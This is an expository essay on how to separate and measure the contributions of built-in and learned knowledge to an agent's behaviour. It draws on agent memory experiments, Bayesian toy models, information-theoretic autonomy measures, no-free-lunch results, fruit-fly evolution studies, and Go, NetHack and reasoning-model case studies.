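Biologists can sometimes separate the innate from the learned by changing who raises an animal. Zador describes deer mice that were raised by foster mothers of another species but still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. Researchers can run cleaner experiments on software agents, because they can start with identical copies. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 agents spent 30 hours on a virtual island, writing notes as they went. The researchers compared them with 13 newcomers that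 had the same model and weights but blank memory files. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, while two of the newcomers did. In another task, more than half of the newcomers failed, compared with three of the experienced agents. The samples are small, but the notes are the only systematic difference between the groups.

The experiment shows that the notes mattered, but it doesn't quite show that experience did, because someone else could have written them. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where their earlier experience was out of date. Some agents had done the earlier task themselves, while others had a history of it that the researchers had written. Agents succeeded 88% of the time when the written history included a step for checking the result, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves. The agents given that history apparently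 copied the check, since 84% of them made one after their first change, compared with 30% of the agents with real experience. When the researchers left that step out, success fell to 58%.

A memory file can therefore contain either experience or instructions, and the agent may follow either. If the invented history had matched a real one word for word, a model with fixed weights could not have responded to them differently. As with the instruction to pull left, only the file's origin shows whether it records experience or gives instructions.

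Agents can also pass on what they have learned. In *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026), one agent turns its experience into a set of documents that another agent can read but not change. *Forage V2* (2026) treats such documents as the property of an organization, which can give them to a different model or keep them after the original agent is gone. The next agent then has the first agent's experience as built-in knowledge, although no human designer wrote it.

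Researchers often use "experience" for both built-in and learned knowledge. *ExpSeek* (2026), for example, divides methods into those that extract experience from training data in advance and those that accumulate it during use. Only the second kind clearly adds to a deployed agent's experience-based autonomy.

Updating the weights after release would let an agent keep what it learns without relying on notes. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. One reason to build such agents is Javed and Sutton's Big World Hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that, to the agent, it will always seem to be changing.

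Weight updates would also make it harder to tell built-in knowledge from learned knowledge. A user can delete a memory file and see what changes, but learned knowledge is harder to remove from the weights because built-in knowledge is stored in the same ones. The developer could still keep a copy of the model as released and give it the same task as the updated model. Any consistent difference between the two would have to come from the updates.

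However, it might not come from that agent's own experience. If a developer trains the next version on sessions from a million users, a new customer receives an agent with a great deal of knowledge about work it never did. For that customer's copy, those sessions are built-in knowledge, just as the pretraining text is.

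## Measuring how far experience determines behaviour

An agent's degree of autonomy depends on how much its built-in knowledge and its learned knowledge each contribute to its behaviour, so telling the two apart is not enough to measure it. Scales of human involvement cannot measure these contributions, because they count approvals and interruptions. Russell and Norvig give no unit for measuring autonomy. The contributions are easiest to work out for an agent that stores its prior and its evidence in the same form.

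### One robot with two degrees of autonomy

Suppose the designer of a cleaning robot expects square B to be dirty on 20% of mornings, and gives this guess the weight of 20 observations. The robot starts as if it had already seen B dirty on 4 mornings out of 20. A camera then shows it the state of B every morning, whether or not it goes there. If B is dirty on k of the first n mornings, the robot's estimate is (4 + k) / (20 + n).

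The designer was wrong, and B is in fact dirty on 80% of mornings. The expected estimate after n mornings is therefore:

(20 × 0.2 + n × 0.8) / (20 + n)

This is a weighted average of the designer's guess and the true rate. The weight on experience is n / (n + 20), which is a natural measure of how much of the estimate is due to experience. Suppose also that the robot goes to B only if its estimate is above 0.5:

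| Mornings observed | Share due to experience | Expected estimate | Does it go to B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | No |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| 21 | 0.51 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 180 | 0.90 | 0.74 | Yes |

The share rises smoothly, but the action changes only once. After ten mornings, a third of the estimate comes from experience, yet the robot does exactly what it would have done with no camera. Between the 21st morning and the 180th, the share rises from 51% to 90% and the action stays the same. Belief and behaviour therefore give different degrees of autonomy. (The table follows the average. In a single run the robot goes to B whenever dirty mornings outnumber clean ones by more than 12, so it could switch back and forth a few times.)

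The task also affects when behaviour changes. If trips to B used a lot of resources and the robot went only when its estimate was above 0.7, it would switch after about 100 mornings. With a threshold of 0.85, it would probably never go.

The phrase "determined by experience" is also ambiguous. If the designer guessed correctly and B is dirty on 20% of mornings, the share due to experience still reaches 90% by the 180th morning, but the expected estimate stays at 0.2. The robot's behaviour is then determined by experience in the sense that different mornings would have changed it, but not in the sense that experience has changed it.

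### When the prior washes out

Russell and Norvig's claim that enough experience can make behaviour effectively independent of prior knowledge holds for this robot. Suppose a second robot watches the same square but starts with a guess of 80%, also with the weight of 20 observations. After n mornings, the gap between the two estimates is 12 / (20 + n), which shrinks towards zero. After 180 mornings, the first robot estimates the probability of dirt at 0.74 and the second at 0.80. Their actions usually agree from soon after the 21st morning, long before their estimates are close.

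For the prior to wash out, as statisticians put it, it must leave some probability for the truth, or for something very close to it. The agent must also keep receiving evidence that distinguishes the truth from the alternatives, and the assumptions built into its model must be correct.

Even a very small starting probability is enough for experience to make a hypothesis the more likely one. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has two hypotheses about a square, that it is busy (dirty on half of all visits) or quiet (dirty on one visit in ten). Each dirty visit multiplies the odds of "busy" by five, so if "busy" starts with a probability of one in a million, nine dirty visits in a row make it the more likely hypothesis. A starting probability of zero never changes, because Bayes' rule can only multiply it.

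A designer who lists only two hypotheses gives every other hypothesis a probability of zero. If the square is actually dirty on 80% of visits, the cleaner will become almost certain that the square is busy, but will still expect dirt on only half of its visits.

The robot with the camera avoids this problem because its prior covers every rate from 0 to 100%, but it assumes that the rate never changes. If the rate fell to 20% after the 180th morning, the robot would need about 160 more mornings to bring its estimate back down to 0.5, because its earlier experience would slow the change just as a strong prior would.

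Without the camera, the robot sees B only when it goes there. With an estimate of 0.2 it never goes, so the estimate stays at 0.2. A better planner would realise that it would lose little by making one trip, which could improve its decisions for months. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even an ideal planner can get stuck.

### A prior that prevents exploration

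AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a prior probability above zero. It then plans perfectly, choosing the actions with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs unlimited computing power.

Its prior depends on a choice of programming language, because environments with shorter programs get more probability. For an agent that only predicts, this choice hardly matters in the long run, because changing the language changes the total number of wrong predictions by only a limited amount. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

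They start with any policy a computer could follow, however poor. Suppose it is "stay on square A", and that staying there earns half the maximum reward. They then construct a prior in two parts:

1. About 99% of the probability goes to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero for ever.
2. The remaining 1% goes to an ordinary mixture of all the computable environments.

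If the agent leaves policy A, it expects at most 1% of the maximum reward, because it is 99% sure of getting nothing. Staying earns 50%, so it stays. While it stays, both parts of the prior predict the same percepts, so nothing it sees can change its 99% certainty. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, the agent leaves A only if it expects A to earn almost nothing.

Given a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit of a sequence right, AIXI would score one third on a prediction task where random guessing scores a half. Its predictions about the results of its own policy would become accurate, but it would never learn how other policies perform.

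In one class of environments where no mistake is permanent, however, an agent that looks far enough ahead eventually behaves optimally, whatever its prior. Deliberate exploration also helps. An agent called BayesExp explores this way and approaches the best possible average performance in every computable environment, but it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful or dangerous.

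Leike and Hutter regard their priors as unnatural, and no sensible designer would choose one. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior that would exclude them. The robot without a camera shows that a milder version of the problem can arise from an ordinary guess and a short-sighted rule. The textbook claim that experience makes behaviour independent of the prior therefore holds only if the prior lets the agent have the relevant experience.

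### Information from one state to the next

The share n / (n + 20) can be calculated only because the robot's prior has an explicit weight. A neural network has no such number, so researchers have looked for measures that need only a record of what the agent and its environment do.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made what they called a tentative proposal. They measure how much an agent's present state reveals about its next state, to someone who already knows the recent history of the environment. In symbols, with S for the agent's state and E for the environment's:

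Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The number m sets how far back the environment's history goes.

A purely reactive agent scores 0 bits. If the state of the floor alone determines what a simple vacuum cleaner does next, someone who knows that state learns nothing more about its next action by looking inside the cleaner.

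A clock whose single hand moves through 12 positions scores much higher. To someone who doesn't know the time, all 12 next positions are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Seeing the current position removes all of that uncertainty. Russell and Norvig denied any autonomy to a clock whose adjustments were pre-set, but this measure ranks a clock well above an agent that responds to its surroundings.

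Even the clock's score depends on what else is in the room. Suppose a lamp on a separate timer, which doesn't affect the clock, is on while the hand is in positions 1 to 6 and off for the rest. Seeing whether the lamp is on narrows the hand's position to six possibilities, so the score falls to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, although the clock itself hasn't changed. Someone who has watched the lamp for the last seven hours knows when it last switched and can work out the exact position, so the score falls to zero.

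Bertschinger and colleagues recognised difficulties of this kind. Their formula works well if the agent cannot affect its environment and the two do not combine in complicated ways to produce the agent's next state. If the agent fully controls the environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and using the simpler A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ). When the agent and environment affect each other, a record of what happened may not show which of them caused a pattern. They offer a causal version of the formula for cases where the interactions are known. They also question the division between agent and environment, which every version assumes.

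Bertschinger's 2009 research summary reports a close relationship between autonomy, measured this way, and memory. The clock fits this relationship well, since the position of its hand is a memory of the time. But that memory came from whoever set the clock, not from anything the clock perceived.

### Tracking the measures during training

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, calculated these measures at successive stages of training. They also split the information about an agent's next state into parts. Some is unique to the agent's present state, some is shared, meaning that either the agent's state or the environment's reveals it, and some is synergistic, meaning that only the two states together reveal it. For example, if a light is on when two switches are in different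 positions and off when they match, the position of one switch reveals nothing about the light, but the positions of both reveal whether it is on. A₀, the version of Aₘ that uses only the environment's present state, is the unique part plus the synergistic part. A* is the unique part plus the shared part.

In the first experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid in which food could appear in any corner. It gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost one for each move. At each step, the food had either a 4% or a 10% chance of vanishing. Ingel and colleagues defined the agent's state as the corner or corners it was heading for.

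As the agent's policy improved, the shared information rose because the agent's destination more often matched the food's position. The autonomy measures fell as the policy approached the best one. When food vanished only 4% of the time, the best policy was always to chase it, and the unique information dropped to zero. Ingel and colleagues suggest that a good policy leaves less room for choice than a bad one. Because these measures fall as training improves behaviour, they don't reliably show how much training has shaped it. The training method also calculated the policy from the grid's known rules, so the agent did not really learn from its own percepts.

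The second experiment tested memory. A neural network had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1, one symbol at a time, while the environment hid the current symbol with a fixed probability. Ingel and colleagues tried 11 probabilities from 0 to 1 and trained 30 networks at each. They paused training every 100 steps, ran each network for 600 steps, and recorded the state of its memory.

With the pattern hidden 90% of the time, one network's accuracy rose from about two thirds, which it could get by always choosing 1, to nearly 100%. Across the experiment, A₀ made up only a small part of the total information about the network's next state when the pattern was hidden half the time or less, and most of it when the pattern was hidden more often. This fits the idea that an agent becomes more autonomous when it can't rely on what it currently observes. But A₀ itself fell when measured in bits,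 and its share rose only because the total fell faster.

Ingel and colleagues also tested whether the measures predicted how well networks coped with changes. When they replaced one visible symbol in five with the wrong one, networks with more unique information tended to do better, especially those that had trained with the pattern mostly hidden. Then they changed the pattern to 2, 2, 2. Most networks copied the new pattern when it was visible and went back to 2, 1, 1 when it was hidden. The information measures had no notable relationship with success on this test.

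The second test is more relevant to Russell and Norvig's definition because it shows a network acting on an assumption that is no longer true. The pattern had been the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights and use its memory just to track its position in the pattern. The measures describe that memory while the weights stay fixed, because the calculation assumes that the agent's rule does not change during the recording. Each measurement therefore describes the agent with its weights fixed, even when the purpose is to follow the agent as it learns.

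### Ninety-seven automata

The networks in the memory task all had the same design. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021), by contrast, compared agents that solved the same task with different internal structures. The agents were very small networks of logic gates, each with at most four hidden units between its sensors and motors. They evolved by random mutation and selection over 50,000 or 150,000 generations.

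Each automaton had to follow a winding path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times under each of three conditions and kept the automata that completed every path:

| Meaning of the turn symbols | Successful automata | A₄, from recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols with fixed meanings | 50 of 50 | About 0 bits |
| Two symbols, with meanings reassigned for each trial | 31 of 50 | About 1 bit |
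| Four symbols, with meanings reassigned for each trial | 16 of 50 | About 1 bit |

In the first condition, evolution could build in the fact that one symbol always meant left. In the second, an automaton usually had to discover the symbols' meanings during the trial and remember them. Storing which of two possible codes applies takes one bit, and Albantakis thinks this is probably the bit that was measured. The four-symbol automata needed no more than one bit, since none of them used both of the sensors that carried the symbols, and two used neither.

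In this case, the measure agrees with the textbook. It is close to zero when the key fact is built in and about one bit when the automaton has to learn it. But the agreement depends on how much history the measure includes. Albantakis used the last four sensor readings and warns that the bit might disappear if the calculation included more. The automaton got its information from earlier readings, so anyone who knew them all could work out what it remembered.

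This is a serious problem for using Aₘ to measure experience-based autonomy. As m grows, the calculation removes more of what the agent has learned from its surroundings. Albantakis notes that with a long enough history, Aₘ may capture only random noise inside the agent. Aₘ would also still count a clock's position if nothing in the room indicated the time. Bertschinger and colleagues were trying to measure independence from the environment, and an agent that learns depends on its environment for everything it learns. Albantakis takes the middle position that memory frees an agent from its immediate surroundings and should not be discounted altogether.

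Automata in the same condition scored almost identically on the recorded measure, although some had loops between their hidden units and others passed signals only forwards. Scores on a causal version, which considers every state the automaton could be in and not just those that occurred, varied much more within each condition. So did a separate measure of how far hidden units, rather than sensors, directly caused the movements. Albantakis concludes that two systems with the same behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. This may hold for independence from the environment, but all of these automata had fixed rules throughout their lives, and differences in wiring do not show which learned more.

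### Information from percepts to actions

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, take nearly the opposite approach. They define plasticity as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. For each action, they measure how much the observations so far reveal about it beyond what the agent's earlier actions reveal, then sum these amounts.

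An agent whose actions depend only on how much time has passed, such as the clock, has zero plasticity. The agent that keeps scores for two levers has a plasticity of about 1.6 bits over four pulls if the left lever gives a reward on 20% of pulls and the right one on 80%. The agent that looks up the same choices in a table has the same plasticity, because plasticity depends only on the agent function and the environment.

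| | State to next state (Bertschinger and colleagues) | Percepts to actions (Abel and colleagues) | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive vacuum cleaner | 0 bits | Above 0 bits, if dirt is unpredictable | No |
| Clock with 12 positions | 3.6 bits | 0 bits | No |
| Lever agent | Above 0 bits | 1.6 bits over four pulls | Yes |

Neither measure separates the learning agent from both of the others. Plasticity counts every response to a percept, including a reflex. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) finds the behaviour that maximises plasticity. In a test world with two states and two actions, this behaviour was a fixed reflex that always took one action in the first state and the other in the second. In a larger world, the agent could enter a room where it could move freely or one where every action sent it to a random place. It chose the random room,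 which gave it the most unpredictable percepts to react to.

Plasticity can also be zero when an agent learns. Suppose the right lever always pays and the left one never does. The lever agent pulls left, loses, and then pulls right three times. It has found the better lever, but its plasticity is zero because nothing else could have happened. Abel and colleagues accept that plasticity is zero in every fully deterministic environment. If a coin toss decided beforehand which lever would always pay, the same agent's plasticity would be 1 bit.

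They also suggest measuring the effect of percepts on an agent's policy instead of on its actions. This would be closer to Russell and Norvig's idea, since a reflex never changes its policy. But it requires a clear distinction between policy and memory. The lever agent could be switching between two policies, "pull left" and "pull right", or following a single policy that depends on the agent's scores.

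### Varying the prior and the experience separately

A more direct method is to change what an agent starts with and what it goes through, one at a time, and see which makes a difference. For the cleaning robot, this means combining two initial guesses with two kinds of square:

| Designer's guess | True rate | After 10 mornings | After 180 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.20, stays away | 0.20, stays away |
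| 20% | 80% | 0.40, stays away | 0.74, goes |
| 80% | 20% | 0.60, goes | 0.26, stays away |
| 80% | 80% | 0.80, goes | 0.80, goes |

The designer's guess determines the expected action in every row after ten mornings, and the true rate determines it after 180. Experience therefore goes from having no influence on behaviour to determining it completely, while its share of the estimate rises from 33% to 90%. The comparison also works for the robot whose designer guessed correctly. Its behaviour never changes, but the second row shows that it would have changed on a different square.

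A tester could keep reflexes out of the result by giving every agent the same final percept after different histories. The reactive cleaner would then do the same thing each time, and so would the clock if it had run for the same length of time. The lever agent's choice would depend on which lever had produced a reward, even if the levers were completely predictable. This test therefore ranks the lever agent above the other two, which fits Russell and Norvig's definition better than the ranking from either information measure.

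In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that intelligence tests must control for both built-in knowledge and experience, because unlimited amounts of either can produce a highly skilled system that generalises poorly. He wants to measure how efficiently a system turns the two into skill. Two robots that became equally autonomous could therefore differ in intelligence if one needed far less experience.

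The results depend on which priors and environments the tester chooses. If the two squares were dirty on 20% and 30% of mornings, all four robots would usually be staying away after 180 mornings, so neither the guess nor the square would seem to matter. An agent's degree of autonomy is therefore relative to the task, the amount of experience, and the range of priors and environments compared.

A language model's experience is much easier to vary than its built-in knowledge, because changing what it absorbed in pretraining means training another model. The virtual-island experiment varied only the agents' notes, so it could not show how large the notes' effect was compared with that of pretraining.

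## When built-in knowledge works better and when learning does

Russell and Norvig argue that a rational agent should be autonomous, because what it learns can make up for gaps and mistakes in what its designer built in. But learning does not always improve performance. An agent spends time and makes mistakes while learning, and a fixed rule sometimes does better. Even a good learner needs some assumptions it did not learn.

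### Why every learner needs assumptions

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that past examples alone never determine what to expect from a new one, because many generalizations fit the same examples. He used the term "bias" for anything else a learner uses to choose among those generalizations.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the problem with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Someone who has tasted six kinds still has four possible ways to label the other two as tasty or not. Each untasted kind is tasty in two of the four labellings, so a learner that treated all four as equally good could only guess.

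David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems extend this to an average over all possible problems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that any two learning algorithms have the same average error on unseen cases if every possible problem gets equal weight and each prediction counts as either right or wrong. One of these theorems is the basis for Zador's remark that no learning method is completely general.

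A three-day version can be checked by hand. Each morning, an algorithm predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

Suppose one algorithm always predicts that the oatmeal will be "tasty", while another starts with "tasty" and then repeats whatever happened the day before. Only the second learns, but both are wrong half the time on average. If the oatmeal is bad all three days, the learner makes one mistake and the fixed rule makes three. If it is bad, good and then bad again, the learner makes three mistakes and the fixed rule makes two. So the theorem gives no general reason to prefer either learning or fixed rules.

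The No Free Lunch theorems also don't show that all algorithms are equally good in practice. Wolpert writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that they should "in no sense" be read as advocating equal weights for all problems. The weights are a tool for showing that an algorithm's success depends on how well it fits the problems it meets. Wolpert adds that the unequal likelihood of real problems isn't enough to justify preferring a particular algorithm, since an uneven distribution could just as well favour a different one.

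Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this still concedes too much to equal weighting. If every history of the oatmeal is equally likely, yesterday's bowl carries no information about today's, and learning is impossible by assumption. They defend a weaker claim that needs no weights. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. They add that many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, such as a list of candidate rules, and that these methods can be justified as good ways of using data given that model.

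Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that built-in assumptions need not be very restrictive, because a general preference for simple patterns helps with many problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all possible data is complex by this measure. Of all 1,000-bit strings, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets, however, usually compress well.

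To test how general neural networks' preference for simple patterns is, researchers rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into "images" and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks fit the correct labels more easily than random ones, although the tables have no spatial structure. Untrained language models were also more likely to generate simple sequences. This preference is built in but includes no facts about airlines or advertising, which supports Botvinick and colleagues' view that built-in knowledge can stay generic, at least when there is plenty of data. With little data or time, an agent may need more specific built-in knowledge.

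### When learning is worth the cost

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when an agent should learn and when it should follow a fixed rule. Their agent chooses between two levers over a lifetime of T pulls. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0. The risky lever gives an average reward of μ, which stays the same throughout a lifetime. Across lifetimes, μ follows a bell curve centred on −1, so the risky lever is usually the worse choice.

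Whether built-in knowledge or learning works better depends on three quantities. The spread of μ across lives, σₚ, measures how varied the agent's possible worlds are. The noise in each payment, σₗ, determines how many pulls it takes to estimate μ. The lifetime, T, limits how long the agent can use what it has learned.

The best plan is to try the risky lever n times, estimate μ, and then stay with whichever lever looks better. Lange and Sprekeler choose the n that gives the highest expected total:

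n* = the n that maximises −n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the expected loss from exploring, because each trial loses one point on average. The second is the expected return from the remaining T − n pulls. The agent's estimate of μ is μ̂, which combines the built-in average of −1 with the results it has seen. The probability that this estimate is positive, in which case the agent stays with the risky lever, is p(μ̂ > 0). E is the average over possible lives. An agent that never explores gets 0.

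Putting some numbers into the formula gives:

| Variety σₚ | Noise σₗ | Lifetime T | Chance that the risky lever is better | Best number of trials | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 16% | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 16% | About 22 | About 25 |

In the first row, the agent should not explore because its worlds are too alike. In the third row, the risky lever is better in about one life in six, as in the second row, and an agent that knew at birth which lever was better would benefit. But the payments are so noisy that by the time the agent could find out, it would have lost more than it could expect to win back. The same search is worthwhile in a life ten times as long.

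Lange and Sprekeler conclude that behaviour should be fixed if it works in nearly every world or would take too long to learn. The second case complicates Russell and Norvig's advice to let experience take over from built-in knowledge, because a fixed rule can be the best choice even when it is sometimes wrong and the agent could discover the error given enough time.

The boundary between learning and relying on built-in knowledge is sharp. With σₚ = 1 and T = 100, the best number of trials is three when the noise is 1.5 and zero when it is 1.6. Two trials are best in a narrow range between those noise levels, but one trial never is, because it loses the agent a point and a single noisy payment rarely changes the agent's choice.

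Lange and Sprekeler then tested whether neural networks would find the same solution. They used meta-learning, which adjusts a network's weights over many lives. Within each life the weights stay fixed, and the network can adapt only through its short-term memory. Training can therefore produce a network that learns which lever is better, or one that always pulls the safe lever. Botvinick and colleagues describe this kind of training as a way to build in prior knowledge "through learning rather than by hand".

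The networks closely followed the formula, including the shift towards more learning in longer lives, but their behaviour varied near the boundary. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting conditions, on a problem where learning was slightly better in theory. Some never touched the risky lever, while others explored and learned. All 1,000 behaved similarly far from the boundary. An agent's degree of autonomy near the boundary may therefore depend on chance in its training, even when the designer, task and training method are the same.

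A small maze gave similar results. It had a low reward in a fixed place, a medium reward that could be in any of five places, and a high reward that could be in any of eleven. The medium and high rewards moved between lives. Agents trained for short lives walked straight to the low reward every time. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the high one. Agents did worse when their lives were much longer or shorter than those they had trained for, so their built-in assumption about how much to learn could be wrong.

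In all these tests, the world stayed the same throughout an agent's life. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing world, the time between changes would play a role similar to the lifetime. If so, differences between one life and the next favour learning, but rapid change within a life works against it, because lessons go out of date before the agent has benefited enough to make up for the time spent learning them.

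### Fruit flies in changing worlds

Biologists have tested this idea on fruit flies, which can produce a new generation in two weeks. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) separated two aspects of change. The reliability of experience is how well a fly's recent experience predicts the best choice. The fixity of the best action is how consistently the same choice stays best from generation to generation.

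Suppose a fly can lay its eggs in one of two places, and experience correctly indicates the better one 80% of the time. A fly that inherits a preference for one place will do better than a fly that learns if that place is better in 90% of generations, but worse if it is better in only 60%. The better place changes between generations in both cases, so change alone does not favour learning.

The flies evolved for 30 generations under different combinations of reliability and fixity. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports in the doctoral thesis *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* that the interaction of the two determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. Some patterns of change selected against learning.

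A second experiment, which lasted 40 generations, varied how reliable smells and colours were as signals. Where smells were reliable, the flies became better at learning about smells than about colours, and the reverse happened where colours were reliable. Aimee Dunlap said that earlier explanations of why animals learn some things more easily than others had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", according to *UMSL scholar examines evolution of learning* (Lopez, 2014). The flies inherited a tendency to learn from smells rather than the knowledge that a particular smell was good. This tendency is a built-in assumption about which experiences to trust.

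Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, found that learning could also evolve in flies in a constant environment, where the same choice was always best. One possible reason is that a fly with only a weak inherited preference can still benefit from learning the right choice, even if a strong preference would serve it better.

The ability to learn can itself have drawbacks. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reviews an experiment in which flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Three hours later they chose again, with no quinine in either. The researchers bred only from eggs laid in this second round on the jelly that had been free of quinine in the first. They switched which fruit contained quinine between generations so that a fixed preference wouldn't help. The original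 flies showed no detectable learning on this test. Within two dozen generations, their descendants learned quickly and remembered for longer. They also learned better on an unrelated test with smells and mechanical shocks, but they had shorter lives and their larvae were worse at competing for food.

Learning has drawbacks for software, such as computing time and mistakes made in practice, but it does not shorten the software's life. Dunlap's experiments are therefore better evidence about when experience is useful than about how much effort a machine should put into learning.

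### Go with and without human games

The game of Go is close to ideal for learning. The rules never change, each game has a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games without harming anything. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first trained on games between people.

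After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the result can't be credited to learning alone. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used nearly the same learning method but started from human games and some hand-written features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11.

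The researchers also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. Learning from human games helped the imitating network early on but limited how well it could play.

Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from cases like this in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly built their own understanding into programs, which helped in the short run but later held progress back. General methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

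The psychologist Gary Marcus had interpreted the same result differently a year earlier, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). AlphaGo Zero's designers had built in the rules of Go, a network suited to patterns on a grid, and a procedure for searching through possible moves, so Marcus argued that the program was not a blank slate. He thinks that more general intelligence will need more innate machinery, including ways to represent objects, places and causes.

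Marcus and Sutton disagree mostly about how to classify the program's parts. Marcus counts search as innate machinery, while Sutton counts it as a general method. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, removed one item on Marcus's list by learning its own model of each game instead of using the rules to plan. It matched its predecessor at Go, chess and shogi, but it still had a built-in search procedure. Sutton's position fits the knowledge about Go, which the programs could do without, while Marcus's fits the machinery for using that knowledge, which they still needed.

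Learning from experience also left a gap in the play of KataGo, a leading Go program that, too, learned by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mainly by luring KataGo into misjudging large circular groups of stones, and people could learn to win the same way. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but this situation rarely came up in them. Further training against the attack did not fully remove the weakness.

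### NetHack and hand-written bots

NetHack, a computer game from the 1980s, is much less favourable to learning. The player explores a dungeon that is different in every game, a game can last tens of thousands of moves, and death is permanent. Many of the most useful facts, such as which monsters are dangerous to eat, are hard to discover by trial and error.

Hand-written and learned programs competed directly at the game NetHack in a 2021 NeurIPS contest. AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, won, though no entry came close to finishing the game. The median score of the hand-written programs was more than four times that of the neural networks, according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023).

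Lange and Sprekeler's analysis helps explain the difference from Go. A NetHack agent gets noisy feedback, its worlds vary widely, and it needs a very long time to connect an early decision with its result. AutoAscend's programmers already had knowledge that players had collected over decades, so their bot did not have to acquire it by dying thousands of times.

Learned agents then improved by training on the winner's games. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's games and trained networks to imitate it. Their best network beat earlier neural ones but still scored lower than AutoAscend, and they found that larger networks alone would not close the gap. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network trained on AutoAscend's games and let it keep learning from its own. With one type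 of character, the best score for a neural agent rose from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. The improvement depended on keeping the network from forgetting what it had learned by imitation, because early practice covers only the first levels and can erase skills needed later.

This contest is weak evidence against Sutton, because he expects hand-built knowledge to win in the short run. That expectation also makes *The Bitter Lesson* hard to test, since a supporter can always reply that the long run has not arrived. The hand-written bot was still the right choice for someone who needed a good NetHack player in 2021.

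### Reasoning models and what they start with

Language models allow a similar comparison on mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes two models built on the same pretrained model. One of them, R1-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning, without worked examples to imitate. It received rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

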